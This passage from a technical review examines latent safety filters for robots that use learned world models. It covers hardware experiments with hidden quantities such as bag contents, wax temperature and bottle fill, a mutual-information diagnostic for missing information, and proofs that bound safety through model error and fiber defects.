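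Images hide more of the state here than in the car test, because a single image doesn't show how fast a block is tipping, though Dreamer's memory can recover that speed. Images don't show the blocks' weight or friction either, but the paper describes only the blocks' starting positions as varying. The latent state doesn't need to include a quantity that never changes, because the predictor can learn it as a constant.

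### Sweets in an opaque bag

In the hardware test, the position of the sweets matters for safety, but Nakamura and colleagues state that the robot cannot directly recover it from its two cameras and joint readings.

To get a nominal policy that spills reliably, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of a person lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside. A policy trained to imitate these demonstrations was then given an unsealed bag. It spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a reduction of 63.6%. (The paper gives the filtered failure rate as 26.4%, but it also mentions four failures, and 4 out of 15 is 26.7%.) If the filter had no effect, a gap this large would arise about 3% of the time. The spills were also smaller with the filter. The unfiltered policy often spilled about 85% of the bag's contents, while three of the four filtered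 failures involved a single sweet and the fourth lost 24%.

A filter could achieve this by blocking every lift, so Nakamura and colleagues also tested a second policy, which had learned to grasp the bag safely by the middle. It spilled one sweet in its 15 runs, with or without the filter, and the filter did not interfere with it. When a person steered the arm, the filter stopped a sharp pull on the closed end, slowed a side-to-side motion without preventing it, and allowed a lift by the open end.

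However, the 15-run comparison counts spills, not completed lifts. The hard-switching filter that Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues tested on the same task often prevented a spill only by leaving the bag on the table.

The filter can prevent spills even though it cannot see the sweets, probably because the bag's tilt, shape and motion over the last three frames indicate roughly where the contents are heading, provided that the bag is always of the same kind. Trials with other bags support this explanation. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recorded unsafe lift and let the filter intervene. It prevented spills from green and purple bags of the same brand, and from the original red bag on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and differ in weight. For one of these, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it.

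Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the pretrained encoder recognises all of these as similar bags, while the predictor has learned how only one kind moves. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the general problem that errors in the world model can propagate into the learned safety value function. The M&M's bags also looked different, so we can't separate the effect of stiffness from that of appearance in this trial. Still, stiffness and weight barely varied in the training data, and the filter stopped working on bags where they changed.

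### Does the choice of vision network matter?

These tests used two kinds of encoder, one trained on the robot's own recordings and one pretrained and frozen. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, compared several more, all in simulation. They tested DINOv2 in two forms, one with a vector for each image patch and one with a single summary vector per image. The other pretrained networks were: VC-1, trained to fill in masked parts of images; R3M, trained on first-person videos; and ResNet-50, trained to classify photographs. They also trained two networks from scratch, a ResNet along with the world model and a transformer with only the safety filter.

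The filters were tested on three tasks: a humanoid placing an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl, a car seen from above driving at constant speed, and a car with an onboard camera driving to a goal among hazards (CarGoal). A fourth task, following another vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA, tested only the failure classifiers. The table gives the average number of violations per episode over 50 episodes, counting every time step in a failure state as one violation. The first number is for a frozen encoder and the second for one that Tabbara and colleagues fine-tuned while training the filter.

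| Encoder | Humanoid | Car from above | CarGoal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 5.0 | 8.2 | 61.1 |
| DINOv2 summary vector | 1.3 → 0.4 | 5.0 → 0.6 | 48.6 → 30.7 |
| DINOv2 patches | 3.5 → 4.6 | 9.8 → 2.6 | 57.7 → 35.8 |
| VC-1 | 4.8 → 1.7 | 8.9 → 7.3 | 53.5 → 19.4 |
| R3M | 1.9 → 0.4 | 8.4 → 7.9 | 73.4 → 48.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.4 → 5.3 | 8.8 → 5.5 | 54.8 → 19.7 |
| ResNet trained with world model | 3.8 → 8.1 | 4.7 → 4.5 | 48.3 → 35.7 |
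| Transformer trained with filter | 2.8 | 6.0 | 36.0 |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 cases. Six of the 18 frozen encoders produced a filter with more violations than no filter. The reduction in violations sometimes came with a large drop in task completion. In CarGoal, the unfiltered car always reached its goal, but with fine-tuned encoders it did so in only 6% to 32% of episodes. The best result was with the fine-tuned summary vector on the car seen from above, where violations fell by more than 90% and the car still reached its goal in 98% of episodes.

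Another drawback of fine-tuning is that it changes the latent state, so a world model trained on the frozen encoder no longer fits. The fine-tuned filters therefore use the critic alone to evaluate the proposed action. With frozen encoders, Tabbara and colleagues could also use the world model to predict the next latent state, then evaluate that state. On the humanoid task, this reduced violations from 3.5 to 1.9 with DINOv2 patches but increased them from 1.9 to 8.1 with R3M, whose predicted images were visibly worse. R3M seems to encode what the critic needs to judge danger, but not in a form the world model can predict accurately.

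Recognising failures well also does not guarantee avoiding them. In CarGoal, the output of a classifier on fine-tuned DINOv2 patches had a correlation of 0.93 with the true distance to hazards, compared with 0.79 for VC-1. However, the filter with fine-tuned VC-1 had about half as many violations.

Most of these tasks (humanoid, CarGoal and CARLA) also supplied velocities as separate sensor readings, so the comparison measures how well encoders extract what an image shows.

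### Walking robots

In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) applied the approach to a real humanoid, the 1.3 m tall Unitree G1. The filter adjusts the robot's commanded walking velocity, and coming within 1 m of an obstacle counts as failure. Li trained versions with a camera, with LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances directly) and with both, first in simulation and then on 157 recordings from the real robot. The hardware test used ten arrangements of a bin in the robot's path.

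| Filter input | Collisions before real-robot training | Collisions after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The camera filter did much better in simulation, where it reduced the collision rate from 49% to 30%. The simulated figures call for some caution because the unfiltered robot's success and collision rates add up to 104%, even though a run with a collision cannot count as a success. On the real robot, the sensor that directly measures the safety-relevant quantity made the largest difference. Using a world model to predict one step ahead changed no hardware result by more than one collision in ten.

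This filter averages its latent features over the last ten frames. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so it can't show whether the bin is getting closer. That probably matters little at walking speeds of about 0.25 m/s with a stationary bin, but it would matter more for a fast robot or a moving obstacle.

*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) describes a similar set-up on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with two body cameras. The training data were 60 minutes of collision-free remote-control driving, unlike the bag recordings, which included deliberate spills. Forward speed is again fixed, here at 0.5 m/s.

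### Letting the hidden quantity vary

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, ran a comparison that the earlier demonstrations lack. A simulated arm tilts one block so that a second block slides off it onto a third without falling. In one version, the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness change from run to run and the robot is not told their values. In the other, they are fixed. Seo and Bajcsy trained a Dreamer world model and a set of filters for each version, from about 3,000 recordings each time. These are the failure rates with a Dreamer agent as the nominal policy:

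| Filter | Physics varies | Physics fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 56% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 54% | 39% |
| Worst of several sampled predictions | 50% | 54% |
| Robust latent filter | 19% | 18% |

The ordinary filter, built like that of Nakamura and colleagues, helped when the physics was fixed but not when it varied. With varying physics, 82% of the runs in which it intervened still failed. The pattern was the same with a second nominal policy, where the ordinary filter reduced failures from 51% to 35% with fixed physics but only from 42% to 40% with varying physics. Friction, like the cart's brake strength, may become detectable only when it is too late to act.

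The robust filter trains against an adversary that alters the world model's predictions to make them as harmful as possible. To keep the adversary realistic, the altered predictions must stay close to the originals and resemble latent states from the training data. Conformal calibration on held-out recordings sets how far they may deviate. The adversary found bad outcomes that random sampling mostly missed. Without the requirement that predictions resemble the training data, the filter became so pessimistic that the robot never completed the task.

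The robust filter reduced failures from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. Different tapes on the spatula varied the friction. The ordinary filter prevented failures on only some of these surfaces.

### Why a success does not identify the variable

The robust filter selects actions that should work whether the block is slippery or sticky, so it doesn't need to estimate friction. Its low failure rate is therefore not evidence that the latent state contains information about friction.

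The result with the bag of sweets is similarly ambiguous. The latent state may track where the sweets are, or it may track only the bag's pose and motion, which is enough as long as every bag has the same stiffness and contents. Or the filter may have learned little more than that raising the bag quickly by its closed end is unsafe. Any of the three would reduce spills in the 15-run test, but they would lead to different behavior with a nearly empty bag or one whose contents had settled unusually.

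Mootz and colleagues warn that a safe state and an unsafe one can share the same latent state. A test can expose this only if it includes both. For the sweets, that would mean lifting two bags that look the same from outside, one full and one nearly empty, with a motion that spills only one of them.

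## Robot experiments with a hidden temperature and hidden contents

Kim and colleagues tested a robot in safe and unsafe situations that look the same to its camera, which the experiments with the sweets did not do. In one task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax overheats. In the other, the arm tips an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty. The first version of the study, *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, came out in October 2025 and covered only heating. The revised version adds the bottle and the distinction between estimation gaps and prediction gaps.

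An *estimation gap* means the robot's observations don't reveal a violation that is already happening. The cart would have one if it had to obey a speed limit but observed only single images, which don't show whether it is speeding. A *prediction gap* means the robot can recognize a violation but can't forecast it. A weak brake creates this gap because a collision is obvious when it occurs, but images of the cart coasting give no sign that one is coming.

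An estimation gap degrades the failure classifier, and with it the value function and fallback policy that reinforcement learning derives from the classifier. With only a prediction gap, the classifier works on real images, but the world model's forecasts are unreliable.

### A simulated vehicle that stays on the hot plate

Before using a real pan, Kim and colleagues built a simulation in which they knew the hidden quantity exactly. A vehicle drives on a plane with a circular hot region. The vehicle's heat, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises inside the region and falls twice as fast outside it. Heat above 0.8 counts as a failure.

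The vehicle has two simulated cameras, one thermal and one colour. It gets brighter in the thermal image as it heats up. In the colour image, it looks the same while it is in the hot region. If it has overheated, it looks burnt only after it leaves, and it stays that way. Kim and colleagues compare this to toast, whose burnt side you see only when you turn it over. Using 4,000 random drives, they trained one Dreamer world model on colour images and another on both kinds of image, and computed a reachability filter for each model.

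The vehicle then started in the hot region, cool and at rest. The filter that used both cameras accelerated it out before it overheated. The colour-only filter kept it in the region, where it burned.

The value function should be expected to do this with such images. Cool and overheated vehicles look alike inside the region, so the classifier can't mark one as failed without also marking the other. Because a burnt vehicle is unmistakable only once it is outside, nearly all the failures that the classifier can recognise come after the vehicle has left, and the action with the highest value is to stay. Kim and colleagues describe the resulting policy as one that avoids seeing failure instead of preventing it.

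### Wax on a hotplate

The hardware version uses a Franka Research 3 arm with a colour camera and a thermal camera. The wax must stay below 72°C. A program labelled the training images by checking whether the wax region in the thermal image was brighter than 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 72°C. Part of the wax has usually melted visibly by the time it reaches that temperature, so the colour images also contain some evidence of overheating.

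The data were 180 recordings in which a person moved the pan up and down by remote control, some of them with overheating. Kim and colleagues again trained one Dreamer model on colour images alone and one on both colour and thermal images. Both models learned from the same failure labels, which marked each frame as safe or unsafe, so the colour-only model also received this limited information from the thermal camera during training.

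In the tests, the nominal policy held the pan over the hotplate, so preventing overheating depended on the filter. Each filter had 20 trials. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan every time, usually intervening just before the limit. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 trials (85%).

The colour-only filter intervened, often too early. When it took over, the average brightness of the wax was 0.59, well below the limit of 0.75, with a large standard deviation of 0.30. The failure was mainly in the fallback policy, which took control and then left the pan where it was. Kim and colleagues found a likely reason in the world model. When they gave it the action sequence for lifting the pan, it predicted images of a rising pan, but the classifier labelled the predicted states as failures. If lifting and waiting both appear to end in failure, training does not favour lifting.

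A trial ended when the robot had lifted the pan or when the learned classifier reported a failure. The colour-only classifier raises many false alarms, so the pan may not have overheated in all 17 trials. Still, the filter usually failed to make the robot lift the pan, which was the only useful thing it could do in this task.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

For the pouring task, Kim and colleagues recorded 650 trajectories with full and empty bottles. A full bottle looks the same as an empty one until rice comes out. The robot also had a GelSight sensor, a soft fingertip pad with a camera behind it. The camera records how the pad deforms, which depends on the bottle's weight.

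The world model is in the style of DINO-WM. It has frozen encoders for images and touch, and a memory of three frames. The nominal policy is a diffusion policy, a network that produces a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one. Each sequence, called an action chunk, has 16 actions and lasts about a second. The world model predicts eight frames over that second for the shield to check. For the colour-only version, Kim and colleagues kept the same architecture and replaced the touch reading with zeros.

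The colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action chunks that caused a spill, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 would have let most of these spills happen. Even a model that can't tell full bottles from empty ones should predict a higher probability if full ones are common. If half the bottles are full, for instance, it should predict about 0.5 for a decisive tilt. However, the classifier's probabilities are not calibrated, and it may also be unclear whether the rice will start to flow before a one-second chunk ends.

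### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a measurement that can detect an estimation gap before anyone trains a filter. Let Y be the safety label and X the observation. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the observation, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is the *mutual information*:

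I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is zero if the observation is unrelated to the label, and equals H(Y) if the observation settles the label completely.

Computing H(Y|X) requires the true probability p(y|x) of each label given an image, which nobody has. A trained classifier gives an estimate q(y|x) instead. Its average log loss on new data is

L(q) = E[−log q(Y|X)] = H(Y|X) + E[log( p(Y|X) / q(Y|X) )]

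The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the estimated ones. It can't be negative: since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the average of log(q/p) is at most the average of q/p − 1, which is at most zero. So L(q) is at least H(Y|X), and therefore

I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − L(q)

This is known as the Barber–Agakov bound. Dividing it by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the classifier demonstrably removes.

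Kim and colleagues use a linear probe as the classifier. It takes a weighted sum of the frozen image encoder's outputs and turns it into a probability. They train the probe on recordings not used to train the world model, correct its over- or underconfidence on a second set, and measure the loss on a third.

Suppose 10% of frames are unsafe. H(Y) is 0.325 with natural logarithms. A probe that ignores the image and always predicts a 10% chance that the frame is unsafe has a loss of 0.325, so the bound is zero. A probe with a loss of 0.253 removes 22% of the uncertainty, which is the value for colour images of the wax.

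| Task | Observation | Normalised bound | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated vehicle | Colour | 0.182 | 0.864 |
| Simulated vehicle | Thermal | 0.909 | 0.982 |
| Simulated vehicle | Both | 0.903 | 0.981 |
| Wax | Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 |
| Wax | Thermal | 0.801 | 0.969 |
| Wax | Both | 0.853 | 0.979 |

For colour images of the wax, the probe's accuracy is 0.87, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.626. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe frames that the probe classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Most frames are safe, so accuracy can be high even if the probe misses the failures. If 10% of frames were unsafe, for example, a probe that correctly classified 93% of the safe frames and 32% of the unsafe ones would have almost exactly these two scores. It would miss about two-thirds of the failures, and its accuracy would be lower than the 90%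 achieved by labelling every frame safe.

Accuracy is even less informative when failures are rarer. In *FeelWorld*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on vision and touch that predicts, among other things, whether an object is slipping in a robot's grip. Its slip predictions are 99.7% accurate, but a model that never predicted a slip would reach 99.07%, because slips make up only 0.93% of the frames. The F1 score for slips, which ignores correctly classified non-slip frames, is 83.4%.

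### When the bound misleads

A low bound does not prove that the information is absent, because the classifier may have failed to find it. In the wax experiment, the safety label is computed from the thermal image. The image therefore determines the label completely, and the true normalised value is 1 or very close to it, but the bound is only 0.801. In the simulation, adding colour images to thermal ones lowers the bound from 0.909 to 0.903, although an extra input can't reduce the true mutual information.

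A linear probe can also miss a quantity that the world model uses in its predictions. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Linear probes recovered little of the drag from the latent states. Yet when an object was gliding freely, the distance the model predicted shortened with drag at 1.04 times the true rate. Information about drag was evidently available to the predictor in some other form.

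The opposite mistake is possible with the bottle, where the normalised bound for colour images is 0.962. This is higher than that for thermal images of the wax, because rice on the table is easy to see. The bound is calculated from an observation and the label for the same moment, so it cannot detect a prediction gap. The same formula could be used to detect one if it were applied to a later label, such as whether rice has spilled a second from now, with a probe that takes the recent observations and planned actions as input.

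### Testing the latent state and its forecasts

Dreamer's memory might make up for what a single image doesn't show, since wax that has been on the plate for a long time is probably hot. Kim and colleagues therefore tested the latent state after five frames of history, and then the model's predictions over the next 16 steps without new images. At three frames per second, the history covers less than two seconds and the predictions cover about five.

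Their figures imply the following error rates for the wax. Missed failures are shown as a share of unsafe frames, and false alarms as a share of safe frames. The last model received thermal images only during training.

| Model | Missed now | False alarms now | Missed in forecast | False alarms in forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour only | 0% | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Colour and thermal | 1% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.4% |
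| Colour, thermal in training only | 0% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

(In the first version's table, the forecast row for the last model lists the 8.0% of frames that are false alarms as missed failures. That would give this row a different share of unsafe frames from all the others, so the two kinds of error have probably been swapped.)

Each of the three models, including the one with a thermal camera, fails to forecast about a fifth of the failures. The models differ in false alarms. When the colour-only model forecasts a failure, it is wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. Kim and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.90 for the colour-only forecasts and 0.99 for those with both cameras, but the difference looks small because these scores treat "safe" as the class to detect. With "unsafe" as that class, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.87.

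In the wax task, false alarms made the filter less safe, not just overcautious. The fallback policy learns from these forecasts, and some of the false alarms were about the one action that would have prevented overheating.

The test also gives the models little history from which to infer a temperature. A Dreamer model could in principle learn to track how long the pan had been over the plate within a training sequence of about 21 seconds, but a two-second excerpt from the middle of a recording doesn't contain this information.

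### Thermal images in training only

The third model in the table uses *privileged supervision*, which means training with a sensor or label that the robot will not have when deployed. Its encoder receives only colour images, but its decoder has to reconstruct both colour and thermal images. Reconstructing the thermal image well requires a latent state that includes an estimate of the temperature, inferred from whatever evidence the colour images and the robot's recent actions provide. After training, the robot no longer needs the thermal camera.

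When the filter used this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The normalised bound for the colour encoder was 0.15, no better than before, as expected, since no training method can add information to a colour image. The latent state and the forecasts did improve, with roughly 40% to 45% fewer false alarms than with the colour-only model.

The colour-only model had received failure labels from the same thermal camera, so the thermal images must have added information that the labels lacked. A label records only whether the wax is above 72°C. Thermal images also show, for example, that the wax is at 60°C and warming, or that it cools when the pan rises, and the model can learn from this in every frame.

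Tan and colleagues found a similar effect for stiffness in their pushing simulation. One of their models received touch readings as an input but never had to predict them, and a linear probe recovered nothing about stiffness from its latent state. Another model received only images but had to predict touch, and the probe explained 43% of the variation in stiffness. A separate estimator with access to all the sensor readings explained 78%. The prediction targets therefore mattered more than the inputs. On recordings from real robots, force could still be read from the latent state after training when it was both an input and a prediction target.

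### The right action at the wrong time

The filter with privileged supervision reliably lifted the pan, but it intervened earlier than the filter with a thermal camera and at much more varied temperatures. A reachability filter can choose the right action at the wrong time because separate parts of it determine the action and the timing.

The fallback policy only has to rank actions. If several temperatures share one latent state and lifting is better than waiting at each of them, lifting is also better on average, however the temperatures are weighted. The policy can therefore choose correctly without estimating the temperature. The switching rule, however, compares the value with a fixed threshold. The value should be high at 60°C and close to zero at 71°C, so if both temperatures share a latent state, they get the same value, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Kim and colleagues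 similarly say that the latent state supports relative judgements about actions, but not absolute ones about when to intervene.

This works for wax because the same action is right at every temperature. Holding a potato crisp is harder because the gripper has to squeeze more if the crisp is slipping and less if it is about to break.

Privileged supervision also requires that the observations available at deployment carry some information about the hidden quantity. Wax melts visibly, and its temperature depends on how long it has been heating. Colour images of a closed opaque bottle give no comparable information about its contents before the pour, so training the bottle model to reconstruct touch readings would probably not have helped.

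The wax task makes early intervention look better than it would be in practice. The nominal policy's only goal was to keep the pan over the plate, so lifting the pan too soon was not penalized, and a filter that lifted it immediately in every trial would also have scored 20 out of 20. In a kitchen or workshop, where somebody wants the wax to melt, the early and erratic interventions would be a drawback.

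### Calibrated thresholds for the bottle

For the pouring task, Kim and colleagues left the models unchanged and used conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills to set a separate threshold for each model, aiming to miss at most 12% of spills.

For the model with touch, the threshold was 0.24. For the colour-only model it was 0.02, so its shield has to stop the robot whenever the predicted spill probability reaches 2%. These are the results on the robot:

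| Shield | Full-bottle runs with a spill | Harmless pours allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

The two shields were equally safe, but the one with touch allowed more than three times as many harmless pours. Calibration doesn't give the colour-only shield information about which bottles are full, so it can limit spills only by making the shield refuse more often.

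The colour-only shield did little better than chance. It let about 14% of the full bottles spill and allowed 18% of the harmless pours. A shield that allowed a random 14% of pours would let about the same share of full bottles spill and allow 14% of the harmless pours. Mootz and colleagues measure how many refusals a latent state forces by its overlap, the share of safe recorded transitions that it cannot separate from hazardous ones.

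A spill rate of 14% is consistent with the 12% target. The target is an average over possible calibration sets, and with 50 exchangeable spills the true rate of missed spills is between about 5% and 22% for 95% of those sets. The target also applies to single action chunks, whereas the table counts whole runs. Still, a robot that spills one full bottle in seven is not very safe. The better shield refused 40% of harmless pours, which makes the robot not very useful.

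### How far two tasks can be trusted

Twenty trials per filter are enough to support the main result on the wax. The robot lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials with the colour-only filter and in all 20 with the filter that used both cameras. If the two filters had the same chance of success, a difference this large would arise less than once in ten million experiments. The perfect scores are weaker evidence that a filter is reliable, because one that fails one time in ten still has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

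Kim and colleagues also report the best of several training checkpoints for each model, because reinforcement learning was somewhat unstable. This probably inflates the perfect scores, but it makes the colour-only filter's failure more convincing, since even its best checkpoint did not lift the pan reliably.

The diagnostic numbers for the wax are weaker evidence. The researchers divided 40 held-out recordings into 32 for training the probe, four for calibrating it and four for the final measurement. Frames within a recording resemble one another, so a value measured on four recordings may be rather inaccurate. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.22 and 0.80, but it could easily explain the gap between 0.22 and 0.15.

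Kim and colleagues chose both tasks because they could control how much the camera reveals. The experiments therefore show that a latent filter can fail in this way on a real robot, but not how often it would do so in tasks not designed for the purpose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex environments it is harder to tell when a latent state leaves out something important.

### Force, slip and weight on other robots

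Several other groups have tested robots on tasks with a hidden physical quantity. Few use a latent safety filter, but their results help show whether wax and rice are special cases.

The closest parallel is a robot that pulls a sleeve over a person's arm. A camera shows the garment and the arm but not how hard the fabric presses. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a vision policy in simulation. They trained a separate network on real dressing trials to predict the force after each possible action. This network compresses the camera's point cloud into a latent vector and combines it with the last five force readings. At every step, the robot samples actions, discards those with a predicted force above 5.4 newtons, and carries out the remaining action the vision policy rates most likely.

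Sun and colleagues tested the filter with 10 people in 240 trials, divided equally among three methods. Averaged over time, the force exceeded the limit by 0.089 newtons with the filter, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 newtons for two vision policies without one. With the filter, the robot also covered more of the arm (81% compared with 71%), because high force often meant that the garment was caught. At about 4% of time steps, none of the sampled actions had an acceptable predicted force, and the robot took the one with the lowest. The study doesn't include a filter that predicts force from images alone, so its results don't separate the benefit of the force sensor from that of having a filter.

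For gripping, Ma and colleagues compared a vision-only planner with planners that also use touch, in 40 real trials per task:

| Planner | Fragile crisps | Fruit | USB insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision only | 40% | 70% | 37.5% |
| Vision and touch throughout | 47.5% | 75% | 50% |
| Touch only after predicted contact | 82.5% | 87.5% | 75% |

Adding touch alone helped only a little. Most of the improvement came with the full FeelWorld design, which gives contact and slip their own training targets and leaves touch out of the planner's objective until the gripper is predicted to be in contact. Before contact, no action can produce the desired touch reading, and trying to match it interferes with the gripper's approach. The figures measure task success, not safety, though with crisps the two largely coincide. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a real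 robot. Touch made little difference when the hand moved through free space, but raised success by up to 35% in pushing, wiping and stacking.

*PanoTac* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tests a robot on hidden contents. The robot has to tell filled salt bottles from empty ones by weight before it pours. Its fingertip sensor measures pressure and sideways force and costs less than $50. Across this task and two others, policies with touch succeeded in 91.7% of trials, compared with 45.0% for vision-only policies. The policies imitate human demonstrations and contain neither a world model nor a filter, but the results suggest that for hidden weight, adding an inexpensive sensor may be simpler than setting a more cautious threshold.

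A sensor that improves predictions does not necessarily make the robot safer. In *Compact Visuotactile World Models for Lifting*, a single-author study in simulation, Ma (2026) tested a robot that had to lift boxes without exceeding a force of 8 newtons. Touch reduced the world model's error in forecasting force from 0.94 to 0.19 newtons, but assuming the force would stay the same gave an error of 0.11. Adding the world model to a controller that already reacted to touch raised the success rate from 73% to 93% on boxes like those in training. On heavier and more slippery boxes, the rate was 56% with the model and 60% without it. The advantage disappeared when the hidden quantities left the range of the training data, as it did for the filter that Nakamura and colleagues tried on bags of M&M's.

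### Wind and friction as known unknowns

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) takes the classical approach to a hidden quantity, in which a designer names it in advance. A small quadrotor has to stay clear of an obstacle while a fan blows it towards that obstacle. The equations of motion are known except for the force of the wind in two directions. The filter keeps 250,000 candidate values for this force and picks the one that best explains the last three measured movements, which it then uses in a control barrier function.

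With the adaptive filter, the quadrotor never crossed the safety limit in eight flights past the obstacle, but it crossed the limit in six of eight when the same filter used a fixed model that assumed no wind. The adaptive filter also kept the quadrotor safe while a weight swung below it on a rope, and after the researchers cut the rope in flight. A model racing car that estimated its tyre grip in the same way completed its laps on both plastic and rubber tyres. The controller with a fixed tyre model crashed on both.

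AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the filter satisfies the true safety condition if it enforces the condition for at least one candidate that is no more optimistic than reality, and if some permitted action satisfies all the conditions it enforces. On the real quadrotor they used only the best-fitting candidate, which may be too optimistic, so the proof does not fully cover those flights.

The method relies on precise position measurements from a motion-capture system and on a hidden quantity that affects the motion all the time. Wind is such a quantity, and three movements are enough to estimate it. A cart's brake strength could not be estimated from any number of movements while the cart is coasting, because the brakes affect the motion only when they are applied.

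## Proofs about when a latent guarantee holds for the physical robot

AL-Sunni and colleagues could prove a result about wind because they had included it in the equations of motion. A learned latent state doesn't specify which physical variables it represents, so proofs about latent filters start by identifying which physical states the encoder maps to the same latent state. They then establish how much margin a filter needs if it uses only the latent state, and for which hidden quantities no margin is large enough.

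### The latent safe set

In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a *latent safe set* based on the physical states that a designer considers safe. The set contains a latent state only if the encoder maps no unsafe physical state to it, so the physical robot is safe whenever its latent state is in the set.

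The latent safe set can be very small. Suppose the encoder keeps only the cart's distance to the wall, and a cart is unsafe once it no longer has room to stop. If carts travel at up to 3 m/s and the weakest brake decelerates a cart at 0.4 m/s², the longest stopping distance is 3²/(2 × 0.4) = 11.25 m. The latent safe set then contains only distances of at least 11.25 m, even though a cart at 1 m/s with a good brake needs only 0.25 m to stop. If there were no limit on speed, the set would be empty.

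The result depends on what counts as unsafe. If only contact with the wall is unsafe, the distance alone determines whether a cart is safe now, and the latent safe set contains every distance down to zero. The missing speed then causes a different problem, because no model can use the distance alone to predict how it will change.

### A margin for model error

The robot also has to stay in the latent safe set, which is the purpose of a latent barrier φ. In continuous time, the barrier condition is

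dφ/dt ≥ −αφ

where α is now a rate, and a larger α lets the barrier fall faster. The filter can check this condition only against the world model's predictions, which may be wrong. Lutkus and colleagues therefore introduce the *latent-model error* γ (unrelated to the discount factor in reachability). It is the largest difference, over all relevant physical states, between the true velocity of the latent state and the velocity that the model predicts.

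Let L be the steepest slope of φ. The theorem states that if φ starts above −Lγ/α on the physical robot, it never falls below that value. The robot therefore stays safe if every latent state with φ ≥ −Lγ/α belongs to the latent safe set. In practice, the designer moves the barrier inwards by a margin of Lγ/α.

The proof splits the true latent velocity into the predicted velocity and the prediction error:

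dφ/dt = ∇φ · (predicted velocity) + ∇φ · (prediction error)

The filter keeps the first term at or above −αφ. The second term cannot be lower than −Lγ, because the slope is at most L and the error at most γ. Together,

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

When φ reaches −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ cannot fall any further.

Lutkus and colleagues work through an example with two simulated cars. One drives at constant velocity. The other is controlled, can move in any direction, and has to stay at least 4.5 units away from the first. A hand-written encoder reduces the six state variables to three: the cars' relative position and the controlled car's heading. An unmodelled push changes the controlled car's velocity by up to 1, so γ = 1. The barrier is the distance between the cars minus a constant, so L = 1. With α = 2, the margin is 0.5, and the filter has to enforce a distance of 5. The push always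 drove the cars towards each other, yet the controlled car reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5. A larger α would shrink the margin, but the filter would let the cars approach each other faster and then have to correct more abruptly.

The product Lγ can overstate the effect of model error, because it combines the steepest slope with the largest error even if the two never occur together. Lutkus and colleagues also trained an encoder for a cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, and used an analogous bound to prove stability. The bound came to 3.13, while the largest value they found along simulated trajectories was 1.93.

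### Fibers and the fiber defect

In the car example, the encoder keeps the relative position exactly, so it loses no safety-relevant information. When an encoder does lose such information, a small γ does not show that the robot is safe, because γ measures only how well the model predicts what the latent state contains. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) measures the missing information directly.

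The *fiber* over a latent state z is the set of all physical states that the encoder maps to z. Let h be the true safety function, which depends on the physical state and is negative when that state is unsafe. On each fiber, choose one reachable state x_z as a reference. The *fiber defect* is the largest drop in true safety from the reference to any other reachable state on the same fiber:

D(z) = sup over reachable x on the fiber of [ h(x_z) − h(x) ]

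States that are safer than the reference do not count, because they do no harm.

For the cart, let h = d − v²/(2b) be the distance that would remain after full braking. Suppose the encoder keeps the distance d and the speed v but not the brake strength b, which lies between 0.4 and 2 m/s². With the strongest brake as the reference, the defect is v²/0.8 − v²/4 = v², which is 1 m at 1 m/s and 9 m at 3 m/s.

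The bound also requires *calibration*, which means that the barrier must not overstate safety at the reference state: φ(z) ≤ h(x_z). Mootz and colleagues then prove that

h(x(t)) ≥ φ(z(t)) − D(z(t)) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

at all times, where D̄ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The proof follows from the definitions. The robot's physical state lies on the fiber over its current latent state, so its safety is at most D(z) below that of the reference. Calibration puts the reference at or above φ(z), and the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues keeps φ(z) at or above −Lγ/α.

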